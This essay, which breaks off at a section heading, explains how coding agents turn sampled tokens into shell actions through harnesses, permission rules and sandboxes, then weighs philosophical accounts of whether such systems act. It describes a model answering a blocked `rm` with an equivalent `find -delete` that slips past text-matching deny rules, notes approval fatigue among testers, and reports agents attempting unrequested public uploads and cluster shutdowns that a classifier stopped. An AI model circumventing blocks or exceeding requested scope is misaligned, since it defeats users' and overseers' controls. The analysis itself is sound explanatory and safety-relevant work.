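# Whether AI models act or escape, and how to describe what they do without treating them as human

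## How text from a language model becomes an effect in the world

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and gives probabilities for the next small piece of text. Companies now sell these models with software that runs commands on a computer, and together they can edit files, query databases and send messages. Sometimes they do damage, such as deleting a database or running commands on another company's servers without that company's consent. People disagree about how to describe these events. Some say the model did it. Others, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, say that the model only generates text and the software around it carries out the action. Still others attribute it to the people who set up both. People also disagree about news reports that say AI systems "act", "escape" and "go rogue".

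In the simplest case, a model produces some text, a file disappears from a disk, and someone asks who or what deleted it. The answer depends on the steps between the text and the deletion. The example below, with invented names and numbers, traces those steps for a harmless request. A user whose laptop is nearly full types "Free up some disk space" into a coding assistant.

### From the request to the missing folder

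The assistant has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model usually runs in a data centre and consists of weights, which are stored numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file, and they don't change while the model is in use. The harness is ordinary software that supplies the model's input, carries out its tool calls (described below) and feeds back the results. Engineers call a model and a harness working in a loop an AI agent, and one continuous execution on one task a run. This technical use of "agent" leaves open whether anything acts in the philosophical sense.

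The user's five words are a very small part of the text that reaches the model. According to Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, places several things before them: standing instructions for the model in use, definitions of the available tools, a description of what commands may access and when they need approval, any further instructions from the user's own files, and a note giving the current folder and the type of shell. A shell is the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs.

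Software then cuts all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Many models produce intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer or tool call. In the example, the chain of thought is "Find out what takes up the space." The model then produces `du -sh *`, a command that lists the size of each folder. The harness runs it and returns the result as text: `cache` 38 GB, `downloads` 9 GB, `photos` 6 GB.

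With that list now in the input, the model's next output begins `rm -r`, the command that removes a folder and everything in it. One more token will settle which folder. The probabilities might look like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| `cache` | 0.930 |
| `downloads` | 0.050 |
| `photos` | 0.004 |
| all other tokens together | 0.016 |

The draw gives `cache`. In a thousand draws from the same input, about 930 would give `cache` and about four would give `photos`. The probability of the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If `rm` had a probability of 0.60 and `-r` then had 0.90, the probability of `rm -r cache` was 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.93, or about 0.50, so the same request on the same laptop would have led to a different command about half the time.

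At this point the model has produced only text, which counts as a tool call if it is in a set form that the harness reads as a request to run something. OpenAI documents one such format in its guide for the gpt-oss models. A header names the tool, and the arguments follow in a standard notation for labelled data, here `{"command": "rm -r cache"}`. A special token then closes the message, number 200012 for a tool call or 200002 for a finished answer, and the software stops sampling at either one. In the model's output, only these markers and headers distinguish a command that will run from one that appears in an answer as advice. The guide uses a word for desire to explain token 200012, which it glosses as "the model wants to call a tool".

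The harness reads the header, finds the matching tool and extracts the command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own"; the customer's code runs the operation or, for certain tools such as web search, Anthropic's servers do. A harness can apply checks before it runs anything, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments and a pause for human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, goes through rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow, and stops at the first match. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also has a built-in list of read-only commands that normally run without asking the user, which includes `du` but not `rm`. The user in the example had earlier saved a rule that allows commands beginning with `rm`, so the harness passes the command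 to the shell.

The shell starts the program `rm`, which calls the operating system for each file in the folder. On Linux this call is `unlink`. The Linux Programmer's Manual entry *unlink* (2017) defines it as deleting a name from the filesystem, and the file itself is deleted too if that was its last name and no running program has it open. At this level, deleting a file means changing a directory and counting some space as free. Even then, the contents can usually be recovered, according to GNU's manual for `rm`.

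The operating system keeps track of the account under which a program runs. The OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with all the permissions of the real user, so the operating system attributes the folder's deletion to that user. On Windows, it can instead attribute the deletion to a separate account. The current version of Codex there runs commands under accounts that it creates during setup, including one named CodexSandboxOffline, because the Windows firewall had no other way to single those commands out. The name the system attaches to the deletion therefore depends on a decision about firewall rules.

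When `rm` succeeds, it prints nothing. The harness adds an empty result and a success code to the text and sends all of it to the model again. Bolin writes that Codex resends the full conversation each time, so the server does not have to remember the previous request. The growing text and any changes on the disk link one step to the next. This time the model outputs "I deleted the cache folder and freed 38 GB," with the marker for a finished answer, and the loop stops. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also starts another round when the output calls a tool and ends the run when the model gives a final answer. The model's closing sentence, including the word "I", was sampled in the same way as the command. The 38 GB figure is based only on the earlier list and the empty result, not on a measurement of free space.

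### Changing one part at a time

If the model samples `downloads` instead of `cache`, which has a one-in-twenty chance under the invented numbers, the later steps proceed in the same way. The call has the right format, the rule for `rm` still matches, the operating system checks the same user with the same rights, and the command returns the same success code. A different folder is deleted, though no component has malfunctioned. The user could have made this less likely by adding "leave my downloads alone" to the request, which would have changed the model's input and shifted the probabilities, but not the permission rules. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes between instructions in a prompt, which shape what the model attempts, and the harness, which alone enforces what may run.

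If the command still targets `cache` but the user's saved rule denies `rm`, the harness never starts the shell. It returns a refusal as text, which becomes part of the model's next input. The run can continue, and a likely next output is another command with the same effect, such as `find cache -delete`. The rule against `rm` does not cover this command, because such rules check the text of commands rather than their effects. Anthropic warns that its deny rules can miss even `rm` itself when a command calls it by its full path. (In manual mode, Claude Code separately prompts the user about `find` with `-delete`, even if a broad rule allows `find`.) A rule that denies the entire shell tool takes effect earlier, by removing the tool's definition from the model's input, so the input lists no shell for the model to call.

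A read-only disk stops the deletion at a later step. The model's output is identical to that in the successful case, and the harness approves it. The shell starts `rm`, which calls the operating system. The operating system returns an error, listed as EROFS on the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page. The folder remains, and the error message goes back to the model as text. The same output has now led to a deletion on one machine and none on another, which counts against identifying the deletion with the output.

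Engineers build sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, to limit what the commands run in them can reach. In Wiesen's account of Codex, the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. OpenAI says that, by default, Codex on a user's own machine has no network access and can write only in the active workspace. A stricter read-only mode lets Codex inspect files but requires approval for edits and commands.

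Sandboxes vary widely in strength. Wiesen's first Windows prototype blocked the network mainly through settings that well-behaved programs respect. He calls that protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Some harnesses have no sandbox. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares the architecture of several coding harnesses, found one that relies entirely on permission checks inside the program.

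The last change puts a person between the harness and the shell. In manual mode, Claude Code displays the command and waits for the user to answer. If the user answers yes, the command runs. If the user answers no, the run normally stops, unless the user adds a comment, in which case Claude Code sends the comment to the model as text and the run continues. This appears to give a person the final decision on every command not already on an approved list.

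How much approval prompts help depends on whether people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

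Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so the size of the gap may differ for people working on their own machines. The decline over a session fits what habit would produce. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In those sessions, the "approval" of a command often comes from a second automated system rather than a person.

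### Who sets what

Several parties had set the conditions for the deletion before the user typed anything.

| Part | Who sets it | Its role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, through training | They make `cache` far more probable than `photos` |
| Format of tool calls | The developer, who also trains the model on it | It turns a line of text into something that runs |
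| Standing instructions and tool definitions | The harness author, with additions from the deploying organisation and the user | They tell the model that a shell is available |
| Permission rules | The harness author (defaults), the organisation, the project team, the user | They let `rm` run without a question |
| Sandbox | The harness author builds it; the organisation or the user chooses the mode | It limits which folders `rm` can change |
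| Account and its rights | The user or the organisation's administrator | They determine what the operating system permits |
| Request | The user | It starts the run |
| File names and contents | Whoever made the files | They supply the word `cache` |

One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic each develop models and write a harness for them. According to Anthropic's documentation, when settings in Claude Code conflict, the organisation's managed settings take precedence, followed by command-line options, the user's settings for the project, the team's shared settings and the user's general settings, so an employee may be unable to lift a restriction the employer has imposed. Users who can choose their permissions often choose broad ones. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

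File names, file contents and command output (the bottom row of the table) all enter the model's input, and they may come from people with no connection to the user. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) therefore proposes a harness that treats all such text as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor to a shared project can modify. If a model deletes a folder because it is named `cache`, the person who named it contributed to the deletion, though hardly anyone would say that this person deleted it.

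Results depend on so many settings that it makes little sense to attribute them to a model alone rather than to a configured system. A configured system is a particular model with its harness, instructions, permissions and safeguards. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use the term more broadly, to include the environment and the user or institution that delegates the task. They point out that changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can change the outcome even if the weights stay the same.

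### Sequences that nobody wrote

In an old-fashioned clean-up script that deletes caches, a programmer typed the line that contains `rm`, so anyone tracing a deletion can find that line and usually its author. No programmer typed the command in the example. People wrote the harness, the `rm` program, the permission rules, the request and much of the model's training text, but the command was sampled from probabilities that depended on a list of folders that neither the model's developer nor the harness author had ever seen.

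One such step is easy to survey, but Bolin mentions that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If each of twenty steps has only three plausible commands, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion, and each result changes the probabilities for the next step. Small risks also accumulate. If each step independently has a one percent chance of producing a command the user would object to, the chance of at least one such command in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real steps are not independent, because an error message may prompt a correction, and a wrong assumption in the text may influence everything that follows. When the text approaches the maximum length the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit an early remark such as "leave my downloads alone."

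Older software can surprise its authors too. A chess program plays moves its programmers never considered, but it can only play legal moves, whereas a shell accepts any command that the programs on the machine support.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports a real case that reverses the disk-space example. The researchers had models small enough to run on local hardware try to reproduce known software flaws. In a preliminary run, the smallest model got into a loop that filled the writable disk, and the researchers then set limits to keep it from happening again. Filling the disk was not part of the task, but the loop and the missing limit are enough to explain it without a hidden aim.

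Other unplanned sequences look more purposeful. In one that Anthropic describes from inside the company, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the next step was an attempt to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a long session produced commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier stopped both. Anthropic selected these cases to advertise the classifier, so they don't show how often such things happen. They do show that a sequence can include steps that its user did not request and would probably have refused.

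Someone could read a complete log of the example, with every token, rule and system call between the request and the missing folder, and still not know whether anything in it acted or whether the folder was lost without an actor, as when a falling branch breaks a window. If something did act, it could be the model, whose output named the folder, the harness, which started the shell, the two together, or one of the people in the table. It is also unclear how an incident report should describe the deletion. "The model deleted the folder" leaves out the harness and the saved rule. "The user's account ran `rm`" matches the operating system's records but doesn't explain to the user why the folder is gone.

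## What philosophers require before something counts as an action

Philosophers of action start by distinguishing what someone does from what merely happens to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* introduces the subject with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if one subtracts the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. A sleeper's arm may rise because someone tickles her, and on film this could look the same as a deliberate movement. Similarly, someone could read the complete log of the disk-space example and still not know whether it records an action.

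The verb in a sentence also doesn't show whether something acted. In his 1971 essay "Agency" (in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson looked for a grammatical sign of action and found none. "He blinked" and "he spilled the coffee" may each report an action or an accident. People say a script deleted their files without thinking it acted as a person does. So the sentence "the model deleted the folder" is weak evidence of what its author believes and no evidence of whether the model acted.

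### Acting for a reason

Davidson argues that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. He compares three ways a man might spill his coffee. The man may empty his cup on purpose, knowing it holds coffee; he may empty it on purpose, thinking it holds tea; or someone may jog his hand. The spill is his action in the first two cases. In the second he didn't mean to spill coffee, but he did mean to empty the cup, and these are two descriptions of the same event. Mistakes can therefore be actions, so an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has still sunk the *Bismarck*, and someone who gets a sum wrong has still done a calculation.

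Davidson held that an action is intentional because a reason causes it. The reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to the barber's because he wants a haircut, but he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson argued that the difference must be that this desire caused him to go.

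The reason also has to cause the movement in the right way. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief cause the movement that would get him what he wants, yet he does not let the man fall intentionally. Something similar could happen with software if a model wrote `rm -r cache` in an answer, as advice to the user, and a faulty harness treated the command as a tool call and ran it. The folder would be deleted, as the model had advised, but by accident. Philosophers have proposed many ways to define the right kind of causation, and Davidson doubted that any would succeed. In the introduction to his essays he admits that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

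In the ordinary version of the disk-space example, "freeing disk space" is a suitable description. The line `cache` 38 GB in the model's input also helps to cause the command, since a different list would have changed the probabilities. The dispute is over whether anything in the model amounts to a belief that the cache is large. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI systems "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed" and that this suggests they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. This argument infers an absence from a lack of knowledge, so it supports withholding the word "action" on Davidson's terms but can't show that no action took place.

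The desire raises a different difficulty, because the user supplied it. *Active Inference* (2026) defines agency as the capacity for intentional, rational and explainable action. It treats an action on another's behalf as less than fully autonomous, because the action conforms to the other's mental states. But Davidson's test doesn't require full autonomy. A removal worker who carries a stranger's piano upstairs is acting, because he has taken on the task for his own reasons, such as his wages. The question for the disk-space run is whether anything in it corresponds to taking on the task, or whether the request simply changes the output.

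Random sampling complicates the case further. Suppose the chain of thought had ended "delete the cache" and sampling had then produced `downloads`. If the candidate agent is the model alone, the sampling routine looks like the person who jogs the coffee drinker's hand. If it includes the sampling routine, the result looks more like a slip of the tongue. Applying Davidson's test therefore requires first deciding whether the sampling routine is part of the agent.

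In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe approached action through the question "Why?", put to the person acting. Her best-known example is a man moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house. The water is poisoned, and he hopes their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally. If he replied to one of the questions "I was not aware I was doing that," his action would not be intentional under the description in that question.

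According to Anscombe, the man also knows what he is doing without observing it. An observer has to look at a board to find out what someone is writing on it, but the writer normally does not. When the result differs from what the writer meant, the mistake is in the writing, not in the writer's idea of it. Davidson objected that a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally without knowing, or even believing, that he is succeeding. Anscombe's defenders reply that he knows he is making them as long as he can check and correct the copies. Other counterexamples have still led many philosophers to weaken her condition. Some require only that people normally know what they are doing, and others only that people believe they are doing it.

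A model can produce good answers to the question "why?", but it doesn't arrive at them in the way practical knowledge requires. If the user asked after the deletion why it ran `rm`, the answer would probably be "to free up space," followed by "because you asked me to." These answers come from the text of the run so far. If someone had edited the log to show the deletion of `photos`, the model would probably have produced an explanation for deleting `photos`. Its answer depends on a record, as an observer's does. Its training text also contains many human explanations of human actions, so it would produce an answer of the right form whether or not it had practical knowledge.

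Some philosophers doubt that people have the special knowledge Anscombe described, so this verdict isn't final. Peter Carruthers suggests that we know our own actions by the same processes we use to interpret other people, only with far more information. If so, a model's reliance on a transcript makes it less different from people than it seems to.

### Guidance and self-maintenance

Both accounts take deliberate human action as the model for all action. In *Agency* (2026), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. Harry Frankfurt raised the problem in 1978 by comparing a spider walking across a table with a spider whose legs a boy pulls in the same pattern with strings. The first spider moves its legs, while the second spider's legs merely move. The lecture handout *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*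 reasons that the contrast between doing and happening is the same in spiders' lives as in human lives, and that spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders or in people.

The weakest step may be the claim that spiders lack intentions. A companion page, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, illustrates the doubt with *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders, but also quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler's view that spiders very likely lack intentions of the conceptual kind. One could also accept that spiders act but deny that the contrast is the same in humans.

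On Frankfurt's own account, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides while it is happening, whatever came before it. The climber's slipping hand is not an action, because he would not have adjusted it if the rope had turned out to be sticky. Guidance does not require constant correction. Frankfurt describes a driver who is satisfied with his car's speed and direction as it coasts downhill. The driver does nothing, but he guides the car because he is ready to intervene. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Ezio Di Nucci uses this account to argue for abandoning causal theories altogether, on the view that control identifies agency.

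A single `rm` command does not meet this standard well, because once the shell has started it, neither the model nor the harness adjusts anything until it finishes. A whole run meets it better, because it includes adjustment towards a result. The folder sizes affected the choice of command, and if that command had been refused, the model would probably have used a different one with the same effect, just as the coasting driver would have made adjustments if conditions had been different.

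It is less clear whether the guidance is the *agent's*. Frankfurt noted that a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement serves a purpose and is regulated, but a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person. A harness that retries a failed network connection three times also regulates its behaviour, and nobody would call that an action. We can at least tell from a spider's body what would have to do the guiding, but a model's run has no such obvious boundary.

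*Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, sets three conditions for even the simplest agent. It must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. It must be a source of that activity, altering its exchange with its surroundings instead of just undergoing it. And it must regulate the exchange by a norm of its own, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it maintains its own membrane and chemistry and dies if it fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, existing artificial systems lack even this minimal agency on the 2009 account, since they have no metabolism to maintain.

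The disk-space run most clearly fails to meet the norm requirement. A full disk is a problem for the user, but the model in its data centre stays the same whether the disk has 38 GB free or none, and the run ends as readily after a failure as after a success. Even when the run and the disk share a machine, there may be no self-regulation. In the vulnerability experiment described earlier, a small model's loop filled the disk it depended on, and the researchers, rather than the loop, then set limits.

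Engineers might try to build in the missing stakes. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Sixin Chen and Taizhou Chen (2026) use three conditions from the same school of thought: a body that bears the consequences of what it does, participation in exchanges that change both sides, and a future that can be lost. They find that an ordinary chat model without memory fully meets none of these, and that a personal assistant that saves notes for later sessions meets only the second. They count six existing systems as meeting all three. In one, four language-model agents negotiate over a supply of power that runs down each turn, and an agent whose supply reaches zero shuts down permanently.

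A critic who follows Barandiaran could object that the power supply is a number in a program and "dying" is a rule that a programmer wrote, whereas a bacterium's membrane would break down without anyone writing a rule. Chen and Chen define a body by its causal role, so for them a simulated one is enough. The two sides disagree about whether the norm has to arise from the system's physical upkeep or only has to govern what the system does next.

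### Less demanding accounts

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, proposed a test based on predicting behaviour, without reference to metabolism or hidden inner states. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts. The design stance uses what the thing was built to do. For example, the software that runs a model will stop sampling when a certain marker appears. The intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) credits him with giving early AI research a justification for describing machines in words usually reserved for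 conscious agents.

However, the method must add to what we could already predict. Dennett remarked that one could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew it would stay put. The disk-space run meets this requirement more easily. Someone who knew nothing about tokens could reason that the system wants to free space and believes the cache is the largest folder, and would correctly predict both the deletion and the attempt with `find` after a refusal. Calculating the same result from the weights would take billions of multiplications.

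Someone taking the design stance would instead predict that the model will continue a text as similar texts in its training did. The two methods agree about a routine clean-up, so a successful prediction there doesn't favour either. They can differ in unfamiliar situations, which researchers use in experiments on models' goals to try to tell them apart.

Most philosophers who accept the standard theory of action reject Dennett's approach for another reason. They are realists who hold that a system has beliefs only if it contains internal states with the right content. Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. Someone using the intentional stance could predict the machine's replies very well, although it would only be looking them up in a list.

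In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined agency by three criteria instead of by belief. *Interactivity* means that a system and its environment can affect each other. *Autonomy* means that the system can change its state without a direct response to an outside event. *Adaptability* means that interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on which of its features an observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. For example, a program that learns noughts and crosses is adaptable to an observer who sees only its games, but not to one who reads its code and sees a fixed procedure.

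In the disk-space run, the model is interactive. It is also autonomous in this modest sense, because it can write many tokens of intermediate text with no new input. Whether it is adaptable depends on the observer. To the user, the assistant seems to change its way of working after a refusal. An engineer who looks at the weights sees the same numbers before and after the refusal, applied to a longer text.

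Floridi later went further and described AI as "agency without intelligence". On this view, engineers have built systems that can complete tasks successfully without needing to be intelligent, and AI is a new form of agency with no mental states. The disk-space run easily counts as agency in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that causes a change could count as an agent. Floridi's use of the word is narrower, but a system can be an agent in his sense whether or not it had a reason for what it did.

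The table applies each account to the ordinary version of the example, in which the model outputs `rm -r cache` and the folder disappears.

| Account | Condition | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Intentional under some description | Disputed | "Freeing disk space" fits, but it is unclear whether anything in the system intended it |
| Davidson | A belief and a desire cause it in the right way | Disputed | The file list and the request cause the command; whether the model's internal states are beliefs and desires is contested |
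| Anscombe | The question "why?" gets an answer that gives a reason | Met in form | The model can produce such answers, but its training would lead it to do so in any case |
| Anscombe | Knowledge without observation | Probably failed | The answer depends on a transcript; some philosophers say that human self-knowledge also rests on inference |
| Frankfurt | Something guides the movement towards a purpose | Met over the run | Results of one command alter the next; nothing adjusts `rm` once it has started |
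| Frankfurt | The guidance is the agent's own | Disputed | It could be the work of a mechanism, like the widening of a pupil |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | An individual that maintains its own boundary | Failed | People and other software start, maintain and stop every part |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | A source of its own activity | Disputed | The loop issues commands, but only after a request |
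| Barandiaran and colleagues | A norm of its own | Failed | Nothing about the system's survival depends on the disk |
| Dennett | Beliefs and desires help to predict it | Met | They predict the deletion and the second attempt after a refusal |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity and autonomy | Met | The run exchanges data with the laptop and changes state between inputs |
| Floridi and Sanders | Adaptability | Depends on the observer | Behaviour changes with the text while the weights stay fixed |
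| Floridi (later work) | Completes a task without needing intelligence | Met | The folder is gone and the space is free |

The run clearly counts as an action only on accounts that refer solely to what a system does. On accounts that require reasons, self-knowledge or a life to maintain, the run either does not count or its status is disputed. More logs of deletions would not change this, because the same log is consistent with all the accounts.

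### The claim that a model only outputs tokens

Newport's argument, that a model only generates text and other software does the rest, concerns how far along a chain of effects an action reaches, and doesn't depend on any of these theories. In 1965 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect, in which one can stretch the description of an action to include more of its effects or squeeze it to include fewer. If a man turns a key, opens a door, startles someone inside and thereby kills him, one can describe the same hand movements as turning a key or as killing someone.

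The model's part in the example can be stretched in the same way: it output the tokens for `rm -r cache`, called the shell, deleted the folder, and freed 38 GB. Newport's description is the narrowest of these, and it is accurate, but that doesn't make the wider ones false. Davidson held that people "never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," but he did not conclude that nobody ever sinks a ship. If a model can't delete a file because the operating system and the disk carry out the later steps, then no person at a keyboard has ever deleted one either.

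It is also hard to say why a narrow description of what a model does should stop at producing tokens. Davidson remarks that we never do more than move our bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. In *Action and Trying*, Colin McGinn objects that the body is part of nature too. A patient with a paralysed arm may try to move it and fail, so by Davidson's reasoning people never do more than try. The description of the model can shrink in the same way, from producing tokens to computing probabilities. Saying that the model only outputs text already credits it with the work of the sampling routine, which uses those probabilities to pick each token.

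The accordion effect applies only when there is already an action, however. Davidson points out that causation can spread responsibility from an act to its consequences but can't explain why the original act was someone's. In the same essay he considers a man who swings a bat, hits a ball and breaks a window. We say that the man broke the window, but not that the bat did, though its movement caused the break. The accordion effect therefore refutes the argument from later steps but leaves open the main question of whether the model is more like the man or the bat. Newport could accept everything Feinberg said and reply that producing tokens isn't an action. He would then need a theory of action to support his claim, and the number of programs between the model and the disk would no longer matter.

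Sometimes "only" means instead that the model's internal process merely repeats statistical patterns in words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Julia Witte Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this claim. The researchers described invented languages with unusual rules, gave no sample sentences and asked for text that followed the rules, so that familiar word patterns would often lead to wrong answers. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five model set-ups. For every rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, and a few outputs matched difficult translation keys exactly. These are the first results from a larger set of tasks, and the researchers explicitly draw no conclusion about human-like understanding. The results give some support to the view that models represent the content of an instruction, which a realist would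 require for belief. They don't bear on desire, because a system could represent an instruction perfectly without having any reason to follow it.

### Recent arguments about artificial agency

Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. In this kind of training, the system receives a score for each result and is adjusted so that outputs with good results become more likely. Butlin argues that the system therefore produces an output because of what similar outputs led to in the past. A system that also uses a model of its environment to compare possible futures before it chooses may, in his view, act for reasons. Developers now train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, for instance by scoring whether their code passes tests, so the argument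 could extend to the assistant in the example.

Deleting the folder could still be an action even though the assistant's weights no longer change, because an adult who learned to tie shoelaces as a child still acts when tying them. The score is a greater problem for Butlin. Food matters to a rat outside any experiment, whereas a coding score measures what engineers want, and the model is no better off when the score is high. Butlin could answer that the rat didn't choose its rewards either, because evolution set them. That would answer someone who requires an agent to choose its own goals, but not Barandiaran and his colleagues, who require the goals to contribute to the agent's survival.

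Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), stops looking for a single threshold and describes systems by five dimensions: how goal-directed they are, how autonomous they are, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. A system could rank low on acting for reasons and high on the rest, although *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists Dung with Davidson among those who think an agent must act with intention. The disk-space assistant affects the laptop quite directly and plans two or three steps ahead.

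A profile of this kind makes comparisons easier but makes it harder to say whether the assistant acted when it deleted the folder. It shows only that the assistant was agent-like in some respects. Dung can reply that doctors use "healthy" in a similar way, without a threshold. But doctors mostly agree about how to measure blood pressure, while philosophers disagree about how to tell whether a model acts for reasons. Since that is one of the five dimensions, the profile doesn't settle the old dispute.

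Joyce Chai and Peter Railton also use profiles in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. Their seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if its path looks similar. They write that a language model by itself "cannot act on its own", and attribute more consequential agency to systems that add tools, planning and feedback. On their view, the disk-space assistant has a higher agency profile than the vacuum cleaner, though people set most of its goals.

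Later in their paper, they write that AI agents in general will share with humans a fundamental concern for the freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals, and would therefore have an interest in rules of mutual restraint. The objection is that the seven capacities don't establish such a concern. A vacuum cleaner has several of them, and nobody infers that it has an interest in its own freedom. A planner with a goal might calculate that it needs resources, but whether a particular system does so is a question for experiment and can't be inferred from calling it an agent.

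### Consciousness and responsibility

None of these accounts explicitly limits action to conscious beings, and some clearly allow action without consciousness. Barandiaran and his colleagues count bacteria as agents. In his argument, Frankfurt makes no claim about what it is like to be a spider. Defenders of the standard theory that grew out of Davidson's work point out that people can act for reasons without consciously thinking about them, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Anscombe comes closest to linking action with consciousness, because she requires that people know what they are doing in the direct way they know their own minds.

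Even that requirement could concern only what philosophers call access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own states and use the information. Chai and Railton see possible beginnings of this in systems that build models of themselves. They distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of pain or seeing red, and find little reason at present to think that AI systems have that. Evidence that a model feels nothing would therefore not show that it didn't act, or make the deletion any less serious for the user. Ben Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter*, argues that public fascination with the inner lives of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, distracted people from leaked data and hijacked accounts, which were possible whether or not the agents had minds.

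Responsibility is more closely connected with action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls agency a necessary element in assigning responsibility, and Davidson observed that people who name someone as the agent of an event are typically accusing that person or holding them responsible. This explains some of the heat in disputes about whether "the model did it", since to many listeners the sentence sounds as if no one else is to blame.

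However, a being can act without being responsible for what it does. On Frankfurt's account, a spider acts, but it is not to blame for anything. Earlier, in 1971, he had reserved the term "person" for beings that care about which of their desires move them, as an addict may want not to want the drug. Floridi and Sanders held that an artificial agent can be morally *accountable*, meaning that it is the source of a good or bad effect and that people may correct or disconnect it, without being morally *responsible*. Responsibility, in their view, requires intentions and other mental states that the agent may lack.

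People can also be responsible for something they did not do at the time. The user in the example had saved a rule that let `rm` run without asking for confirmation. If the run had deleted `photos`, a friend might well have told the user it was partly their own fault, without needing a view on whether the model acted. Two parties can both be responsible for the same loss, so counting the model as an agent would not by itself relieve anyone else of responsibility.

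Chai and Railton think that, for the near future, responsibility lies with a system's producer or user. They are less sure about cases where neither is at fault, and they compare AI agents to corporations, which courts can fine or break up even though they have no unified mind. A corporation keeps its name and bank account from year to year, so a court has something to fine. The run that deleted the folder, however, ended once it had written its last sentence, and the same weights were running for other customers at the time.

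## Model, harness or whole system: which part would be the agent

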